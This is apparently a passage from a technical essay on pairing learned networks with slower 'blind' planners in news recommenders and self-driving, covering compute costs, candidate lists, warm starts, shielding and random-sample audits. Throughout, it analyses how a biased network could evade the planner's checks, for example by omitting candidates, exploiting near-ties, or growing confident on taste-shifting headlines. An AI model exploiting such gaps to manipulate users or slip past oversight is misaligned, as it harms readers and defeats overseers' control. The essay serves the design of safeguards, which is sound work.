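If computing gets cheaper every year, a planner that is too expensive today will eventually become affordable. A developer can therefore express a cost multiple as a delay. If the planner costs k times as much as the network, and the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, the planner will cost what the network costs now after

log k / log r

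years. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that this price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a tenfold handicap is worth between 1 and 1.4 years. The table also includes a slower rate.

| Planner's cost relative to the network | Price falls 10 times a year | Price falls 5 times a year | Price falls 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.3 years | 0.4 years | 0.6 years |
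| 10 times | 1.0 years | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 50 times | 1.7 years | 2.4 years | 3.6 years |
| 800 times | 2.9 years | 4.2 years | 6.1 years |

Each tenfold increase in the handicap adds the same number of years to the delay, so the delays are shorter than the multiples might suggest. But a developer who waits for prices to fall stays just as far behind competitors who distil, because they benefit from the same lower prices. A developer with enough money can avoid the delay by paying the higher price today.

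The rate is open to dispute, and it has sometimes been much faster. AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, ran on 48 of Google's AI chips. AlphaGo Master, which beat the strongest professionals in January 2017, ran on four and had a rating more than 1,100 points higher. If the chips were comparable, the hardware needed for that level of play fell at least twelvefold in ten months. But this was a research breakthrough in a single game, and nobody could have counted on it.

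Prices could easily fall more slowly for a planner. Prices can fall because chips improve, because researchers find more efficient ways to train and run models, or because sellers accept lower profits. Cheaper chips help anyone who runs a search, but a better way to train language models may do nothing for a planner that chooses headlines. If the planner's prices fall only threefold each year, a tenfold handicap equals 2.1 years of falling prices instead of 1 to 1.4.

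The conversion fails when response time is the limit, because cheaper computing isn't necessarily faster. In a tree search, each simulation uses the results of earlier ones to decide where to look, and a diffusion planner has to finish one refinement before it starts another. If chips become ten times cheaper, a developer can run ten searches side by side for the same money, but each search may take as long as before. Suppose a car's planner takes one second but has to respond within a tenth of a second. If the time for a fixed sequence of computations halves every two years, the developer has to wait 6.6 years, regardless of the price of chips.

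The planner's distance from its deadline then matters, not how much slower it is than the network. The diffusion planner is eight times slower than its copy, but in a car that needs a new route every 100 milliseconds, it misses the deadline by less than one millisecond, so a slightly faster chip would be enough. The hand-written speed planner is about 50 times slower than its copy at producing the next control, yet it meets the same deadline with 95 milliseconds to spare.

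## Letting the network propose and the planner decide

When planning every decision in full would take too much computation, a developer can still use the planner for part of the work. The network might list a few headlines for the planner to choose from, or draft a plan that an optimizer then improves. It might also act alone most of the time, with a planner or a set of rules that can overrule it. All of these designs save computation, but they differ in how much of the planner's blindness they preserve.

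### A short list from the network

Large recommenders already split the work this way. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, describe systems at YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest in which fast *nominators* pick a few candidates from a pool that may hold billions of items, and a slower, more accurate *ranker* chooses among them. The social network X uses a similar design for its "For You" feed, according to source code whose release was covered in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X's ranker is itself a learned network that predicts engagement. A blind version would instead use the fixed planner to score the candidates in the cut model.

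Letting the network propose headlines can greatly shrink the planner's search. With 20 headlines a day, a planner that looks four days ahead has 160,000 sequences to consider. If the network lists five headlines for each day, there are only 625, which is 256 times fewer.

A planner can consider only a few proposed actions and still choose almost as well. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, changed MuZero so that it searched only a sample of actions proposed by its network. With a sample of 50 out of 362 possible moves, it played Go almost as well as with the full search. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, a sample of three out of 18 actions was nearly enough to match the full search, but a sample of two was not. They ran each of these settings only once.

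The weakness is that the planner can't choose a headline that isn't on the network's list. Suppose the site also has headline F, which draws a click today with probability 0.3 and doesn't change tastes, so the cut model scores it at 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. A planner that considers A, B and F shows A, which scores 1.0. But suppose the network, trained on real clicks, has learned to favour headlines that shift tastes, and it lists only B and F. The planner scores B at 0.9 and F at 0.8, so it shows B.

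The planner has followed its rule exactly, so an engineer who checks its code and diagram will find nothing wrong. Hron and colleagues divide a two-stage system's total loss into the part caused by the list and the part caused by the choice from it. Here the whole loss of 0.1 comes from the list, so improving the planner cannot reduce it.

The planner is still guaranteed never to prefer one listed headline to another because it shifts tastes, but the network may have listed those headlines because they shift tastes. If 50 headlines score between 0.99 and 1.01 in the cut model, a biased network can list the five that shift tastes most, and the planner's scores will hardly fall.

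Training the network on the planner's choices may not correct this. In the method that *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) builds on, the network learns from the search's results, which cover only the actions on the list. If A is never listed, the network never learns that the planner would have chosen it.

### Adding to the list

The simplest remedy is to add some headlines at random. If the network lists two of the site's 20 headlines and the designer adds six of the other 18, A appears on the list a third of the time, and the planner scores eight headlines instead of two.

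In a larger catalogue, many headlines might do as well as headline A. Hron and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the items are optimal, ten random picks will include at least one of them about 65% of the time. By the same formula, reaching 95% takes 29 picks, or 299 if only one item in a hundred is optimal. A few random additions are therefore likely to be enough only when good alternatives are common.

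*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) shows that a bad list of candidate actions from the network can make planning worse than no planning. In its example, three actions are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling an action from the network earns 0.2 on average, but a planner that considers only the two most probable actions always earns 0.

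They also point out that adding random noise to the network's probabilities, as AlphaZero does, doesn't guarantee an improvement. They instead draw the list at random according to those probabilities, without repeating any action. The first action drawn is the one the network would have taken alone, and the planner replaces it only with an action that scores at least as well. If the scores are correct, the result is therefore at least as good, on average, as the network's own choice.

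This guarantee is weaker than the one a blind planner needs. Suppose the network gives B a probability of 0.7, F 0.2 and A 0.1, and the designer draws a list of two. A is on the list about 36% of the time, and the planner then chooses it. Otherwise the planner shows B, so readers see B about 64% of the time, compared with 70% if the network had acted alone.

Adding the default action works better and lengthens the list by only one candidate. In the example, A is then always on the list, so B always loses. The planner never shows a headline that the cut model scores below the default. The network could still leave out C, the subscription offer worth 1.1, which would let a headline worth 1.02 that also shifts tastes win instead.

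On a small site, the planner can consider all 20 headlines for today and use the network's lists only for the following three days, which leaves 20 × 5³ = 2,500 sequences. This is four times as many as with a short list for every day, but 64 times fewer than in the full search. Bad lists for later days would make the planner's forecasts less accurate, but the network would no longer limit what the site can show today. I think this is the best version of the design when the catalogue is small enough.

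With billions of items, the developer has to rely on the nominators and should probably train them on the planner's scores rather than on clicks. Hron and colleagues prove that, even if influence is not a concern, two common ways of training nominators separately can leave the whole system no better than one that recommends at random. Their earlier paper, *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* (2020), found that a rule for trying out new items that is nearly optimal in a one-stage system may keep losing reward at a steady rate in a two-stage one, unless the two stages coordinate their experiments.

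### A first draft for an optimizer

Some planners start from a rough plan and improve it a little at a time. A network can supply a good starting plan, called a *warm start*, which shortens the work.

Pulver, Eiras and colleagues (2020) did this for a simulated self-driving car in *PILOT*. Their expert planner first solves a simplified version of the driving problem, which takes most of the planning time, and then passes the result to an optimizer that smooths the route and enforces limits on speed, steering and distance from other vehicles. They used a version of DAgger to train a network to imitate the expert's finished plans, and replaced the first step with this network. The optimizer still minimises the expert's cost function under the expert's constraints.

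PILOT and the expert were tested on 1,000 driving problems in a simulated town that had not been used for training. On the 962 problems that both solved, PILOT took 0.12 seconds on average and the expert took 0.87. The average cost of the final plan was 0.58 for PILOT and 0.57 for the expert, where lower is better. Without the optimizer, the network's plans broke the constraints more often, especially the rule that the car must be physically able to follow the route.

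This suits a blind planner because the optimizer can keep the cut model. But the optimizer finds the best plan near its starting point, which may not be the best overall. Suppose one two-part series scores 0.9 in the cut model and shifts tastes, another scores 1.0 and doesn't, and a plan with one part from each scores 0.6. If the network proposes the series that shifts tastes, an optimizer that changes one day at a time will stay there, because it would have to pass through the worse mixed plan to reach the other series.

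Pulver and colleagues ran the same optimizer from several starting points to measure how much the choice matters. Times and costs are relative to those of the expert's own first stage.

| Starting plan | Change in optimizer's time | Change in final cost | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's first stage | – | – | 99.2% |
| Network | −0.07 s | +2.3% | 96.8% |
| Constant speed | +0.18 s | +2.9% | 95.3% |
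| Constant braking | +0.35 s | +8.9% | 95.3% |
| Constant acceleration | +0.44 s | −0.1% | 91.7% |
| All positions and speeds set to zero | +0.66 s | +9.3% | 89.5% |

The constant-speed start is almost as good as the network's and involves no learning. From this start, the optimizer takes about 0.35 seconds instead of its usual 0.17, which is still less than half the expert's total time. A developer who distrusts the network could use the simple start alone, or run the optimizer from both starts and keep the plan that scores better in the cut model. Doing both runs in sequence would take about 0.47 seconds. This doesn't guarantee the best plan, but the network would no longer supply the only starting point.

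### Rules that overrule the network

In another group of designs, the network acts unless a check fails. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on 300 hours of human driving and ran each route it produced through hand-written checks of whether the car can follow the route, whether the route breaks traffic law, and whether it is likely to cause a collision. If a check fails, the system generates simple alternatives, such as keeping a steady speed or making an emergency stop, and, of those that pass, takes the one closest to the network's route.

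In simulation, the checks reduced collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles and sharp braking from 312.8 to 24.2 events. The car also drove more cautiously, falling well behind the human driver's pace 29.5% more often. The team then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control about 7.9% of the time.

Collisions are fairly easy to check for. The program compares the space the car will occupy at each moment with its predictions of where other road users will be. Everybody agrees on what counts as a collision, the danger is only seconds away, and sensors soon show whether the prediction was right. The checks still missed some failures, partly because they didn't fully allow for uncertainty about what other drivers would do.

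An influence on someone's beliefs is much harder to check. The program would have to compare what a reader will believe after seeing a headline with what she would have believed otherwise, and nobody can observe both. People also disagree about which influences are wrong, since a well-argued article changes beliefs too. Small changes can also add up to a large one. A rule that rejects any headline expected to raise tomorrow's click probability by more than 0.02 through a change in the reader's tastes would accept 40 headlines that raise it by 0.01 each. Together they could have as much effect as B.

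As a simpler check, the developer can test whether the network's choice scores at least as well as the default in the cut model. B fails, scoring 0.9 against 1.0 for A, so the site shows A. The planner scores two headlines instead of 20, and the guarantee is the same as for a list containing only the network's choice and the default.

*Shielding* gives a stronger guarantee where designers can define which situations are unsafe. Before the agent acts, the program simulates the network's proposed action and checks whether a backup policy, such as braking, could still bring the agent to a safe stop afterward. If it couldn't, the backup takes over, so the agent only enters situations from which it can recover.

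But an agent that keeps braking may never reach its goal. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) uses a planner instead. The planner looks five steps ahead for the most rewarding route that stays within recoverable situations, and the agent brakes only if the planner finds none. On eight tasks with moving obstacles, ordinary shielding intervened an average of 124.1 times per episode, compared with 24.7 for the new method. Each planned step took about 0.4 seconds in unoptimized code. The network also trains on the planner's actions, so it needs less correction as training goes on.

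The safety proof assumes a perfect model of a world without randomness, and no news site has such a model. Braking also has no obvious equivalent for readers' tastes, because ceasing to show B doesn't restore the tastes readers had before.

Another difference is that a shield restricts which situations the agent may enter, whereas blindness restricts how the planner scores its actions. The shielded planner uses the network's value estimates to judge what happens after the fifth step, so wrong estimates can lead the agent to take a poor route but not to enter a forbidden situation. In a blind planner, value estimates that include influence would defeat the purpose of the cut.

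Checking every action takes time even when nothing is wrong. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this delay in a system that simulates the network for T steps before each action. If the network takes time t to run, every decision takes at least T·t. For example, a 2-millisecond network and 20 simulated steps require at least 40 milliseconds per decision. If the simulation looks unsafe, the system solves one planning problem to check whether the proposed action can be made safe, and if it can't, solves another to find a replacement.

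They therefore retrain the network on the safety controller's corrections, so that it needs fewer of them. This makes sense, and if the planner were blind, its corrections would be good training data. But a planner that rarely steps in is also easy to cut from the budget, so successful retraining may increase the pressure to let the network act alone.

### Planning only some decisions

A developer can also run the planner only where a mistake would matter most. If the planner uses 800 network evaluations and runs on a fraction f of decisions, the average is 1 + 800f evaluations per decision. Planning 1% of decisions brings the average to 9, about 89 times fewer than planning them all. At SafetyNet's 7.9%, the average would be about 64. Only the planned decisions keep the full guarantee, because the rest rely on what the network has learned.

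The result then depends on how the site chooses which decisions to plan. Editors could list sensitive subjects for the planner to handle, such as elections or medical advice. To find unfamiliar cases, the developer could train several networks on the planner's labels and call the planner when they disagree. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues built works similarly and requested help on about 1.5% of steps. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and if they all pick B, the site won't call the planner.

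Using the network's own confidence would be riskier. If the developer later trains the network on real clicks, it would get more reward when it shows B without interruption, so training would push it to be confident about B.

Suggestibility is a better trigger for planning if the site can measure it. If one reader in a thousand is highly suggestible, planning every decision for those readers adds only 0.8 evaluations to the average decision. The planner would then handle the readers for whom blindness matters most. But any suggestible reader whom the profile misses gets the network's choice.

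### Checking a random sample

The site can also re-plan a random sample of decisions after the network has made them. Readers don't have to wait for the re-planning, and because the site chooses the sample afterwards, the network can't behave differently on those decisions.

If the network disagrees with the planner on a fraction p of all decisions, the probability of finding no disagreement in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 3,000 and p = 0.1%, this is about 5%. So if the developer checks 3,000 decisions and finds no disagreement, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. The check takes 2.4 million evaluations, about a quarter of what the network uses in a day if it makes ten million decisions.

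A rate of 0.1% still allows 10,000 disagreements a day on such a site. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would have to check about three million decisions without finding a disagreement, which means running the planner on 30% of a day's traffic.

An overall rate can also hide errors that affect only suggestible readers. If one reader in 10,000 is highly suggestible, a sample of 3,000 has about a 74% chance of including none of them, so the developer should sample those readers separately.

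The developer will almost always find some disagreement, since even a strong copy can often differ from its teacher, as the Hex students did. Recording how much each of the network's choices loses in the cut model is more useful than checking only whether they disagree. A loss of 0.1 is the whole difference between A and B, while a loss of 0.001 is close to a tie. The developer shouldn't dismiss the ties, because a biased network can shift tastes through them while barely lowering the planner's score.

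Sampling also finds mistakes only after readers have seen them. Suppose the network normally matches the planner, but an update makes it show B wrongly in 1% of decisions. If the site spread 3,000 checks evenly over the day, it would find the first mistake after about 48 minutes on average. By then, the network would have made roughly 3,300 mistakes.
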